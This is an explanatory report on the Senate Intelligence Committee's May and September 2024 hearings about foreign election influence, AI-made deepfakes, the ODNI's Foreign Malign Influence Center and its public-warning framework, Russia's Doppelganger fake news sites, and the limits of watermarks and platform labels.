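# The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2024 hearings on foreign election threats, AI and the ODNI's role

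## The committee, the agencies and the first AI election fakes

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence oversees the United States' intelligence agencies. In 2024 it held two open hearings on foreign threats to that year's elections. On May 15 it questioned Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence; Jen Easterly, who ran the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); and Larissa Knapp, a senior FBI official. On September 18 it questioned executives of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Generative AI had made convincing fake recordings cheap to produce, and the senators wanted to know who would tell voters that a recording was fake.

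Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, chaired the committee in 2024, and Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, was vice chairman. The committee's standing on elections comes largely from its bipartisan investigation of Russia's 2016 operation. Warner recounted that history at a September hearing, the record of which was published as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Threats to Elections in 2024* (2025). He said Facebook had given the committee its first evidence about seven years earlier, and that the evidence grew to include tens of thousands of inauthentic accounts on platforms ranging from YouTube to Pinterest. Russia had spent millions of dollars, and its posts had received hundreds of millions of impressions.

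Based on the inquiry, the committee recommended that the government and companies share more information about foreign activity, that platforms tell users more about where content came from and whether it was authentic, and that outside researchers get more support. Warner presented the September hearing as a check on progress on these recommendations. At the May hearing, recorded in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Update on Foreign Threats to the 2024 Elections* (2025), he said the committee had held open and closed hearings before every federal election since 2016.

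### Influence and interference

Officials distinguish foreign election influence from foreign election interference. The Foreign Malign Influence Center's *FMI Primer* (2024) defines influence as a foreign government's efforts to shape the outcome of an election or undermine democratic processes, and interference as efforts to degrade or disrupt the country's ability to hold the election.

Russia's fake American accounts in 2016 were an example of influence. They included Twitter and Facebook accounts in the names of the Tennessee Republican Party and Black Lives Matter, and Warner said that both had outgrown the real organizations' accounts. Rubio's example of interference was a hacker breaking into a state's voter database. The intelligence agencies assessed that no foreign government attempted interference in 2020 or 2022, so most of what the committee discussed in 2024 was influence.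 The speakers did not always keep to the distinction, and Warner opened the May hearing by describing both influence and interference as forms of "election interference".

### Who did what in 2024

State and local officials run American elections with support from federal agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinated the intelligence work. Haines (2024) explained in *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI* that her office directed collection and analysis toward foreign election threats and shared its assessments with federal partners, Congress, state officials and the public.

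CISA helped states protect their election systems, a job it has had since 2017, when the federal government designated those systems as critical infrastructure. Easterly told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that since the start of 2023 her agency had done more than 340 cybersecurity assessments and 520 physical security assessments, and held 220 training sessions for 9,000 people.

The FBI investigated and passed leads to technology companies, mainly through its Foreign Influence Task Force. Knapp said a lead could be as small as an internet address, email address or phone number with a foreign adversary behind it. The companies then decided how to respond.

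### The Foreign Malign Influence Center

The Foreign Malign Influence Center was responsible for the ODNI's election work. Congress established the Center by law in December 2019 as the Foreign Malign Influence Response Center and dropped "Response" from the name three years later. It began operating on September 23, 2022, according to ODNI's *Foreign Malign Influence Center*.

The governing section of the U.S. Code, *Foreign Malign Influence Center*, makes the Center the government's primary organization for analyzing intelligence on foreign malign influence. The Center must draw analysts from every part of the intelligence community, and it has access to all the intelligence the government holds on the subject. It must give assessments and warnings to federal policymakers and Congress, and its director must report to congressional committees at least once a year. The director can also recommend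 responses if the President or the Director of National Intelligence asks for them.

These duties do not include warning the public. Executive branch policy governs those warnings, and a later administration can change that policy more easily than a statute.

The statute defines foreign malign influence as a hostile effort by, or with substantial support from, the government of Russia, Iran, North Korea, China or another country that the Center's director adds. The effort may be overt or covert, and may target government policy, public opinion or an election. The ODNI's slightly different working definition also includes non-state actors and applies to conduct that is subversive, undeclared, coercive or criminal.

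Congress also barred the Director of National Intelligence from closing the Center until after December 31, 2028. Before closing it, the Director must explain to Congress which other offices can and will take over its work. Defense One (2026) reported that the ODNI nonetheless moved many of the Center's responsibilities to other offices in the summer of 2025.

Jessica Brandt led the Center in 2024. She had come from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in late 2023 to be the Center's first full director, after a period under an acting head. Her deputy, a career official, was also the Election Threats Executive, who leads and coordinates the intelligence agencies' election work. That position was created in 2019 in the ODNI's counterintelligence center and moved to the new Center in 2022, according to The Record's *ODNI appoints new election security leader ahead of presidential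 race* (2024). The Center was small for its wide mandate. The Record reported roughly a dozen staff in March 2024, and Magzter's *Foreign Influencers* put the number at about two dozen that autumn.

### From a piece of intelligence to a warning

Officials use the notification framework to decide whom to tell about a foreign operation. ODNI's *Overview of the Process for the Executive Branch to Notify the Public* sets out the formal stages, and officials told reporters in June 2024 how parts of it work in practice.

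1. Analysts spot suspected foreign activity. Career officials who lead election work at their agencies then decide whether to nominate it for review, according to The Washington Times (2024). The material has to come from a foreign source, be specific enough to act on and be "severe", a test that The Cyber Post (2024) called subjective.
2. The ODNI convenes a Credibility Assessment Group, with experts from several intelligence agencies, to judge how good the intelligence is. If it is too weak, the process stops.
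3. An Experts Group considers whether a notice is appropriate and whether it should be private or public. Its members are senior representatives of those same agencies and of the Departments of Defense, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security.
4. If the Experts Group recommends a private notice, the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security delivers it to the target, for instance a candidate.
5. If it recommends a public notice, the Director of National Intelligence convenes a Leaders Group. The Attorney General sits on it with four cabinet secretaries (Treasury, State, Defense and Homeland Security) and the heads of the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and CISA. They decide whether to go public, in what form, and which agency will speak.

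At each stage, officials weigh the risk to intelligence sources, how specific the information is, and whether a notice would make the operation less effective. The rules forbid partisan considerations and any intent to censor or chill political speech. The process took about a week from nomination to decision, or less than 24 hours in an emergency. Senators complained in May that it was too bureaucratic. By June 2024 it had produced one public warning, about threatening emails that Iranian hackers sent to voters in 2020.

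Under the framework, officials give warnings only when they can attribute an operation to a foreign source, and the Center has no jurisdiction over domestic groups, as ABC News reported in *Presidential election a prime target for foreign disinformation, intelligence officials say*. Officials therefore have to establish both whether a recording is real (authentication) and who made or spread it (attribution). The two fakes that served as the hearings' main examples would both have had trouble meeting these requirements.

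### The Slovak recording

On September 28, 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a clip of about two minutes began to spread online. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk with Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N, about buying votes, but the conversation never took place.

Haines used the case in May to show what a well-timed deepfake could do. The clip came out during the 48 hours before the polls opened, when Slovak law forbids campaigning and media commentary on the election. Haines said experts quickly showed that it was fake, but news organizations and government bodies struggled to expose it, and the victim lost "a very close election". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, went further in September, saying that the recording was Russian-made, that it spread on Telegram and that a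 Russian official echoed it.

*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traced the clip to the public Telegram channel of Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, who posted it at 12:05 p.m. He had forwarded it from a private account under the name "Gabika Ha", and it has not been traced further back. About three hours later Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, where it reached its largest audience. A fact-checker at the news agency AFP counted more than 100,000 views in all.

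Slovak institutions responded during the silence period. According to the chronology in the International Press Institute's case study *Fake Voices of Europe*, Denník N called the clip a hoax at 3:58 p.m., less than an hour after Marček's post. The police published a warning at 4:41 p.m., and AFP published a full analysis shortly before 10 p.m. The platforms' response was weaker. Meta's policy on manipulated media covered video but not audio, according to Women Press Freedom's *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová* (2023). Facebook labeled the clip after AFP's check, but Marček's copy stayed up.

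Smith's claim that Russia made the recording goes further than the public evidence. On the same morning, Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, accused Washington of using blackmail and bribery to secure victory for Šimečka's party. According to IPI, a Russian state news agency carried his statement at 10:43 a.m. Slovak time, more than an hour before the first known public posting of the clip, so he was hardly reacting to something already in circulation. The two could have been coordinated, or two sets of people could have been separately pushing the same story in the last days of the campaign. Daniel Milo, who then led the Slovak interior ministry's center against hybrid threats, saw similarities but said his office could not prove a connection. A prosecutor declined to open a case in January 2024. By March, as Women Press Freedom reported, prosecutors were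 investigating and Tódová had testified, but the clip's maker was still unknown.

The clip's effect on the vote is even harder to determine. Robert Fico's Smer party, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won 22.9 percent against just under 18 percent for Progressive Slovakia, a result that was not especially close. Exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, and the reversal fed headlines about the first election "swung by deepfakes". De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, call that reading reductive. Many of Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and would not talk to them, so the exit polls probably understated his support. Before the election, only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government and more than half already believed disinformation about election manipulation, so on this view the clip repeated what many voters already thought.

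Tomáš Valášek, the vice-president of the party that the clip attacked, doubted that it had cost votes. He told a reporter, whose article the AI Incident Database reproduces, that his party's own analysis suggested it had done better than Smer among voters who decided in the last days. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the clip galvanized disenchanted voters and helped Fico, but describes its analysis as speculative. Neither side has measured the clip's effect, and five points would be a large effect for one recording.

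### The New Hampshire robocall

The American case came four months later. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received a phone call in a faked version of President Biden's voice. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024) records that the call told them to "save your vote for the November election". The advice was false, because people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

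State officials responded quickly and under their own names, without waiting to learn who had made the recording. Easterly told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that their response was a model. John Formella, the attorney general, said that the call was probably criminal, that his office was investigating, and that voters should ignore it. David Scanlan, the secretary of state, then repeated the message across the media. He later said that turnout was higher than he had expected, which is reassuring but doesn't show how many people the call kept at home.

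Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, was behind the call. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Because the operation was domestic, it was outside the Center's jurisdiction.

### The Munich accord

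In Munich in February 2024, weeks after the robocall, technology companies signed the voluntary Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, which covered elections around the world. As Warner summarized it in May, the companies promised a common approach to watermarking, or marking content so people can tell when AI has made or altered it. They also committed to taking down deceptive election content and educating voters.

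The accord's signatories included companies that build AI models and companies that run the platforms where fakes spread, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, OpenAI and Anthropic. Warner counted 20 signatories in May. In September he told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that there were 27, including X, formerly Twitter, which had not sent a representative to the hearing.

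## May 2024: intelligence officials on AI and on who would warn the public

The May 15 hearing, which the printed record misdates as February 23, lasted less than two hours. Haines and Easterly gave opening statements, and Knapp, who ran the FBI's National Security Branch, joined them for questions. Haines said the government had "never been better prepared" to protect an election, and Easterly said election infrastructure had never been more secure. Several senators pressed them on the narrower problem of a convincing fake of a candidate appearing in the last days of a campaign.

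### The threat as Haines described it

Haines described three trends. More foreign actors were trying to influence elections, including some that were not governments. Governments were hiring commercial firms, which often made operations more sophisticated and harder to trace. Generative AI and large-scale data analysis were enabling more actors to run targeted campaigns.

Haines told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that marketing, public relations and similar firms had been involved in manipulating information in at least 48 countries in 2020. She said these firms were often nimbler than a government's own intelligence services, and that some did not know whom they were working for. Warner cited reports by two research companies, Mandiant and Graphika, that foreign governments had hired unwitting people through the freelance sites Fiverr and Freelancer. Celebrities on Cameo,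 where fans buy personal video messages, also appeared to have recorded anti-Ukraine messages without knowing who was behind them.

Haines said AI had made fairly sophisticated content cheaper to produce. (She said "number" instead of "cost", but the ODNI's text has the correct word.) She said AI also let foreign actors produce more messages, adapt them to different languages and cultures, and better hide where they came from. In a written statement to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Knapp said AI gave weaker adversaries abilities they had lacked and gave already capable ones greater scale and efficiency.

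A foreign accent can reveal who is behind an operation. The New York Times' *Russian Disinformation Videos Smear Biden Ahead of U.S. Election* (2024) describes a Russian video of supposed Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump. People quickly discounted it because the soldiers wore masks and had Russian accents. Outside experts told the newspaper that some Russian propaganda videos used AI to obscure accents.

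Haines called Russia the most active foreign threat to the election. Russia wanted to weaken trust in American institutions, deepen social divisions and reduce Western support for Ukraine. China had a sophisticated influence apparatus but worried about the consequences of exposure. The agencies had assessed that China did not try to change the result in 2020, and they had no information that it would do more in 2024. Iran was becoming more aggressive and, like Russia, wanted to stoke discord. CNN (2024) reported that the National Security Agency had collected intelligence on Chinese and Iranian capabilities for making deepfakes.

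### Checking whether a recording is real

The intelligence agencies had an authentication group through which election security staff could quickly reach media forensics experts when a suspicious foreign recording appeared. The group's tools for detecting and characterizing falsified media included technology from Semantic Forensics, a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. Its members also consulted technical experts outside government. In her remarks, Haines gave no figures on how quickly or reliably the group worked.

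Under conditions Haines set, state and local officials could ask for help through the FBI if they suspected that a recording was synthetic or manipulated and it either broke a law or had a tie to a foreign actor. The New Hampshire robocall would have qualified because it was probably a crime, but a lawful fake of unknown origin would not have. In May 2024, most states had no law on election deepfakes.

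### Rubio asks who would speak

Rubio compared the problem to a hurricane, for which the National Hurricane Center issues warnings that people of both parties act on. He did not know who would issue such a warning if a fake video showed a Senate candidate making a racist comment 72 hours before election day.

His questions drew on a CNN report from February. Lyngaas (2024), in *Biden officials confront limits of federal response in exercise*, described a drill in the White House Situation Room in December 2023. The second-ranking officials of the FBI, the CIA and the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice considered a scenario in which Chinese operatives used AI to make a video of a Senate candidate destroying ballots. For nearly an hour they discussed how to respond, including whether to tell the public if they were not sure that China was responsible. Nobody volunteered their agency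 to make the announcement, and the group preferred to let state election officials lead.

Lyngaas also reported why officials hesitate to warn the public. A warning can spread the fake further, and if an American may be involved, officials fear they will seem to be influencing the election or restricting speech.

Rubio told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he did not see what a state official could add, beyond repeating that a federal agency had called the video fake. He asked what would happen if someone released a fake recording of him six days before an election. Haines said she had not attended the drill and understood that the account of it was inaccurate, but she did not say what was wrong with the account. She said there would be a public statement in a case like the one Rubio described.

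Rubio then asked who would tell the American people if officials knew the video was fake but could not yet say who had made it. Haines said she could. Rubio asked whether anyone had established that. She said she was hesitating because a state or local official might sometimes be better placed to speak first, with federal agencies following. When Rubio asked who would choose the speaker, she cited the notification framework.

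Rubio had asked which person would warn the public, and the answer he received was a committee. According to The Record's *Officials defend election security efforts* (2024), the Center largely handled the framework. Haines had also said that a case would go through the framework "if it's intelligence", but she named no process for a fake that a journalist or a campaign discovered first.

### The two precedents

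Haines cited the government's 2020 announcement about Iran as a model. In the weeks before that year's election, Iranian operatives posing as the Proud Boys, a far-right American group, emailed threats to voters. They also distributed a video implying that people could cast fraudulent ballots from overseas. John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, and other officials exposed the operation. Warner remembered the ODNI, the FBI director and the head of CISA speaking together, and praised the Trump administration for it.

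The Iranian case shows that officials from several agencies can warn the public before the vote. It does not answer Rubio's question, because the officials knew who was responsible.

Haines's other example was a video in the news that day, in which a woman calling herself "Olesya" said she had worked at a troll farm in Kyiv and that visitors who were "probably C.I.A." had directed the farm to stop Trump from winning. The CIA called the claim "patently false", and Haines repeated the denial at the hearing. She attributed the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that Microsoft tracks. The next day an intelligence official told The New York Times that the agencies' analysis had found that the woman's voice was synthetic.

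This was an unusually easy case. The CIA was denying a claim about its own conduct, so it could respond without authenticating the video or finding its maker. It has no such knowledge of what a Senate candidate said in private. The response was also slower than Haines's "immediately" suggests. The video began circulating in April, at least two weeks before the hearing, and two weeks would be too long in the closing days of a campaign.

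### Judging the content or naming the source

James Risch, an Idaho Republican, asked about false claims made by Americans. His example was a 2020 letter in which 51 former intelligence officials suggested that the Hunter Biden laptop story looked like a Russian operation. Rubio had brought up the letter earlier, saying that social media companies then blocked articles about the laptop and that many Americans now believed the intelligence agencies had interfered. Risch asked whether Haines would tell voters that such a claim was false if she knew it was.

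Haines declined that role, telling the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that she was not sure she was "the best arbiter of what is true and false". She said her responsibility toward former officials was to make sure they did not disclose classified information. If the agencies could establish that something was false, they would tell the officials they serve, but perhaps not the public. Warner thought a proven domestic falsehood would probably be a matter for the FBI, and he did not want the Director of National Intelligence commenting on an American's domestic statement.

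Angus King, a Maine independent, proposed a different role for Haines. When intelligence showed that a message came from abroad, he wanted officials to say so at once, whether or not the message was true. He did not want the government to become "the truth police". He said that people at a Maine town meeting judge speakers partly by who they are, and that nobody may speak there with a bag over their head. He called the notification framework "a bureaucratic nightmare". Haines replied that officials could use it to reach an expedited decision within 48 hours, and King said that should be the standard.

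King's rule suits an office with a foreign mandate, fits the Center's expertise and keeps intelligence officials from judging campaign claims. But attribution can take much longer than authentication. Knapp described an iterative process in which the FBI traces a message's origin, gathers intelligence and serves legal demands for records. When John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, asked whether she could do that under an election deadline, she said it would depend on the case.

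In Slovakia, exposing the fake took hours, but its maker was still unknown months later. If New Hampshire's officials had waited until they knew who made the robocall, voters might have gone to the polls without a warning. Rubio returned to this point in his closing remarks, saying that officials do not need to know who made a video to say that it is fake.

But a federal official who says so without knowing the source risks intervening in a domestic dispute. The person who made the fake may turn out to be an American, and the Center's mandate depends on a foreign link. Rubio acknowledged that supporters of the candidate who benefits from the fake may also see the warning as help for the other side. Adam Hickey, who had worked on election security at the Justice Department, told Lyngaas that officials would face that accusation unless their proof was "virtually undisputable". He said that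 if they could expose a foreign government's role, voters could consider the source when judging the message.

Foreign operations often amplify opinions that Americans already hold. Rubio worried that naming the source of such an operation would make people who sincerely held those opinions look like foreign agents. Warner answered that if officials could trace a large number of posts to Cuban intelligence, Floridians should know that their neighbors had not written them.

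Warner wanted a process, assigned in advance, for deciding who would speak in the last 30 days or the last week before the election, and he thought the speakers should be credible to both parties. A joint appearance like the one in 2020 would help, although all the agencies answer to the same president, who may be on the ballot. In November 2024, ODNI, the FBI and CISA issued another joint statement, about a Russian video (ODNI, 2024).

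None of these positions works for every fake. King's works best when intelligence agencies quickly identify a foreign source. Rubio's is more useful to voters when a fake of unknown origin appears in the last days before an election, but it requires a speaker whose authority doesn't depend on finding foreign involvement, such as the state official who spoke in New Hampshire.

### Cornyn's doubt about AI

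Cornyn questioned whether AI mattered much. He said campaigns had never been "exemplars of truth telling" and that it made little difference whether an algorithm or a person produced a lie. Warner replied in part by praising Texas for banning deepfakes of political candidates.

Some evidence supports Cornyn's view. Security firms told The New York Times that Russian groups such as Storm-1516 had so far mostly avoided AI tools. The exercises described in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (2024) suggest that ordinary precautions also work against many AI threats. Participants thought an impersonator was unlikely to fool election offices with fake instructions from the state, because official channels for policy changes already exist and officials check with each other in group chats. For a flood of AI-written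 complaints, the advice was to make spam harder to submit and to prepare standard replies.

Those precautions protect election offices, where staff can call a colleague to check, but voters usually can't do that. Cornyn's argument is also stronger for false accusations than for false recordings. A voter can discount an accusation by considering who made it, but in a false recording the candidate appears to confess in their own voice. Officials and outside experts told The New York Times that AI-altered audio had proved more effective than altered video.

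### How ready the states were

State officials needed practice and technical help if they were to speak first. Easterly praised New Hampshire's response to the robocall and Arizona's preparations. Adrian Fontes, Arizona's secretary of state, had run exercises in which local election officials had to respond to deepfakes of him on the day before an election. He also brought in local media so they would recognize such a fake and know how to report on it.

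At a May 10 exercise for journalists, a speaker used only a few prompts and a local reporter's public LinkedIn profile to generate a fake story accusing the reporter of fraud, according to News From The States' *In role-playing elections officials for a day, journalists grapple with AI trickery* (2024). The story came with a picture of the reporter in an orange jumpsuit and a New York Times watermark.

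Easterly said CISA had held 70 tabletop exercises since the start of 2023, in addition to the assessments and training sessions, and had hired ten regional election security advisers. It sponsored 230 security clearances so that election officials and others could see classified intelligence, and sent weekly reports on security weaknesses to nearly 1,000 election organizations. In her written statement to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, she added that more than 1,300 state and local officials joined CISA's national exercise in 2023. The agency also published a guide to generative AI and election security in January 2024.

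King said some election officials had told him they weren't getting the support they needed. Easterly answered that CISA was providing more services in more places than ever. Her figures support that, but they mostly cover protection against hacking and physical threats, and a state can be well protected against both without a plan for a deepfake. CNN had asked election officials in all 50 states about deepfakes. Lyngaas reported that fewer than half of the 33 who replied pointed to training, policies or programs designed to deal with deepfakes.

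Easterly also named the Center as a major improvement since 2020. Warner had suggested that the government brief companies whose platforms foreign agents were using, and she replied that the Center made such classified briefings possible. The briefings help companies and officials act on intelligence, but they do not provide what Rubio was asking for, which was someone to speak to the public.

### The deepfake bills

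On the day of the hearing the Senate Rules Committee, which handles federal election law, approved three bills sponsored by its chair, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Feiner (2024), in *Senate committee passes three bills to safeguard elections from AI*, reported what each would do:

| Bill | What it would do | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act | Require a federal report for election offices on the risks of AI | 11–0 |
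| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban certain deepfakes of federal candidates made to influence an election or raise money | 9–2 |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act | Require disclaimers on political ads that AI had substantially created or altered | 9–2 |

The two 9–2 votes understated the opposition because they excluded absent senators' proxy votes, including those of Republicans Mitch McConnell and Ted Cruz against both bills, according to Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security* (2024). At the intelligence hearing that afternoon, Warner already doubted that Congress would pass a national law on deepfakes.

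The bills would not have settled who warns the public, though the ban would have let a candidate sue whoever was responsible for a fake. On July 31 Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass the ban and the disclaimer bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the Rules Committee's senior Republican, objected to both.

Fischer argued in the Congressional Record (2024) that the ban was too broad, used vague terms, would chill protected speech and could reach ads made with ordinary editing programs. Klobuchar replied that lawyers from both parties had drafted it narrowly, with exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting. Fischer also objected to the disclaimer bill on free speech grounds, but Klobuchar said she still hoped for a compromise on disclaimers that fall (Congressional Record, 2024).

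Supporters reintroduced the ban on March 31, 2025, and the Senate sent it back to the Rules Committee, according to LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025). Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it among federal AI bills in August 2026. In late July 2026, a little over three months before the midterms, two Democratic lawmakers reintroduced another bill against deceptive AI campaign ads, according to IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026).

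## September 2024: technology companies on AI, fake news sites and labels

The September 18 hearing took place 48 days before the election. Three executives testified: Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs and chief legal officer; Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president; and Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs. X declined to send anyone, and James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, said several other companies had also turned down invitations. Platforms can label a fake, slow its spread or remove it without going through the notification framework, but the senators disagreed about when platforms should do so.

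### Warner's letters to the companies

On May 14, the day before the first hearing, Warner wrote to the companies that had signed the Munich accord. In the letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024), he asked nine questions and gave the companies ten days to answer. He asked whether they attached provenance data to media made with their products, what resources they gave independent media and civil society groups, and how a victim of impersonation could report a fake. He also asked whether they would join a common database of content that broke their rules.

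*Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024) reports that twenty companies replied, including X, and that Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota did not. Warner said many of the companies had clear policies against misuse but showed a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement". He found that few gave victims of impersonation a clear way to report it, and that there was little sustained work with local media and election officials, who may be the first to come across a fake. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, later drew on the replies to score how well companies had kept their commitments, with scores ranging from "met" to "not met".

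### What the companies had seen of AI

Walker said foreign governments were experimenting with generative AI to probe for software vulnerabilities, write phishing emails, and produce fake websites, articles and social media posts more efficiently. But he said Google had "not yet seen AI bring about a sea change in these attacks".

Clegg said AI tactics had not so far impeded Meta's ability to disrupt operations. That does not mean AI made no difference. Meta finds operations mainly by how their accounts behave, so AI could make posts more persuasive without making the accounts harder to find.

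Smith said that Microsoft had seen a Russian group post an AI-altered video that morning in which Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate, seemed to say things at a rally that she had never said. He argued that AI is especially good at detecting AI-made content. However, one detected video is little evidence of how many go unnoticed.

Older methods were still in use. Walker said most of the disinformation Google saw coming out of Gaza was pictures from a different war.

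### The Doppelganger sites

The senators' main example was a set of fake news pages that needed little AI. Warner showed slides of the Russian-made pages, which looked like Fox News and Washington Post articles and came from a campaign known as Doppelganger. On September 4, the Justice Department had announced it was seizing 32 internet domains the campaign used.

In the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent explained how the copies worked. Two Moscow companies, Social Design Agency (SDA) and Structura, ran them under the direction of Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior aide to Vladimir Putin. They registered web addresses close to the real ones, such as washingtonpost.pm instead of washingtonpost.com. They copied the Post's design and logo, and put a real reporter's name and photograph on the articles. The menus linked to the real Washington Post site,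 so a reader who clicked on them would have found genuine journalism. One article argued that support for Ukraine was a mistake and that the Biden administration should "just make a peace agreement and move on".

Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, asked whether a Google search could lead people to the copies. Walker had not checked. According to the affidavit, search engines generally did not index them, and anyone who typed in the bare address saw a blank page or an error. Only the full link to an article worked. Accounts posing as Americans posted these links in social media comments, and the campaign also bought ads. Meta's records on the ads, cited in the affidavit, showed images and videos attacking American politicians that appeared to be AI-made. Several of the accounts involved had names like "CNN California".

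In the fall of 2023 SDA began planning a campaign for the American election, with messages for voters in six swing states. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, said the planning documents named his state. Another plan called for 200 Twitter accounts, four in each state, half of them dormant. Warner said the Russians had also targeted Latinos and Jewish Americans, and DFRLab's *Doppelganger* (2024) describes at least one website made for a Jewish American audience. The plans don't show how many people SDA reached.

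The government seized the domains under trademark and money-laundering law, so it did not have to prove that the articles were false. The money-laundering claim was based on the operators' having paid for the domains on behalf of Russians under US sanctions. Rubio, who was wary of content moderation, agreed that companies should take down such copies of news sites. Smith called them counterfeits and said that terms of use across the industry prohibited them.

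Warner asked why Meta had not caught the copies on Facebook. Clegg replied that in the previous 48 hours Meta had banned Rossiya Segodnya, a Russian state media organization that he blamed for much of this activity. But the affidavit attributes the copies to SDA and Structura, so the ban would not necessarily have kept them off Facebook.

### What watermarks can and cannot do

Companies that make AI models can build a watermark into the models' output. Walker said that Google's tool, SynthID, marks AI-made text, audio, images and video. Under the C2PA standard, provenance metadata records a file's origin and reveals tampering. Clegg said the companies had made progress since Munich on common standards for watermarks and provenance metadata. A platform could then detect another company's invisible mark in an uploaded file and tell users that AI had made the file.

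These methods depend on the cooperation of whoever makes the content. Warner said of the Russian operators, "They are not going to put the watermark on." Clegg agreed. A watermark can show that a particular company's model produced an image, but an image without one may still be fake. Disclosure rules, such as YouTube's requirement that creators say when realistic material is synthetic, have the same weakness, because SDA would not comply with them.

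Watermarks would have been even less useful against the copied news pages. The logo, byline and web address deceived readers, and people can copy all three without AI. Even if every AI-made image online had carried a watermark, a copied page with a false article could have had no watermark to detect.

In a March 2026 letter to 17 companies, Warner urged platforms to develop or buy tools to detect manipulated media that has no watermark or credentials, according to his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026).

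### Other ways to expose a fake

Clegg's preferred method was to remove the networks of fake accounts that spread the content. Meta had removed more than 200 since 2017, and had recently disabled dozens of accounts in a Chinese operation aimed at Sikhs in the United States. It looked for patterns of behavior, especially fake accounts working together. This method works whether or not AI made the content, and it doesn't require Meta to decide whether a post is true.

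But operators can replace the accounts. Clegg said Meta had first identified Doppelganger two years earlier and had blocked about 5,000 of its accounts and pages in three months of 2024, yet its copies still appeared on Facebook. SDA expected such losses, and one of its plans called for many "perishable" accounts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube.

Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, suggested labeling posts by country of origin, such as with an "R" for Russia, so that readers could judge the content for themselves, knowing that it did not come from "Joe, down the street". Smith called the idea interesting. When King asked whether companies could tell that something was foreign, Smith said, "not always, but often, yes."

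A country label would be least reliable for posts by the operators who work hardest to hide. The affidavit describes a Doppelganger operator who used at least three layers of rented servers to conceal their location, and an SDA plan to use servers in the United States. If a platform relied on server location, it might label a Russian post as American, which would be worse than no label. Lankford raised a separate problem, that once people have shared a post 50 times, nobody knows where it started.

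Smith wanted to begin by labeling genuine content. Microsoft had helped the Republican National Convention attach provenance data to more than 4,000 images so that people could check whether a picture came from the convention. Unlike a foreign operator, a real campaign or newspaper has a reason to mark its work. But readers can treat missing provenance data as a warning only if most genuine content has it and platforms display it. Google was only about to start using it in ads, search and YouTube. Smith also said the companies needed to deal with people who strip the data out, and Warner said some of his bipartisan AI bills addressed attempts to get around watermarks.

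Several speakers thought a skeptical public was the best defense. King recalled Estonian officials telling him that their citizens shrug off propaganda as "just the Russians again". Walker described short YouTube videos that teach people to recognize manipulation, and said independent research had found effects lasting for months. But general skepticism may not help much against a fake page that looks like the reader's usual newspaper.

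### A proven fake with no known author

Ossoff asked the executives about a deepfake that attacks a candidate shortly before an election. In his scenario, experts can show it is fake, but nobody can firmly attribute it to a foreign actor. Rubio had asked federal officials almost the same question in May.

Clegg said Meta would label such a fake to tell users that its truth was in serious doubt, and could also reduce its circulation. Smith said Microsoft did not face the same issue because it did not run that kind of consumer platform, but that the industry had to be ready to label the fake and notify the public very quickly. Walker added that Google would notify the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. He had told Kelly earlier that YouTube removes manipulated media that is demonstrably false and harmful.

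Clegg's answer was more direct than the answers Rubio had heard in May, because Meta would act on proof that the recording was fake, without waiting to learn who made it. But a label on Facebook doesn't reach people who see the fake on X or Telegram. Even on Facebook, one widely viewed copy of the Slovak recording had stayed up after fact-checkers exposed it. None of the executives said how quickly their company would act, and Smith wanted confidence "approaching certainty" before acting.

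Walker's plan also had a gap, because the task force dealt with foreign influence and in Ossoff's scenario nobody has established a foreign link. The executives named no other government contact for such cases. Nobody mentioned the Foreign Malign Influence Center in the spoken record, although Easterly had said in May that the center made classified briefings to companies possible.

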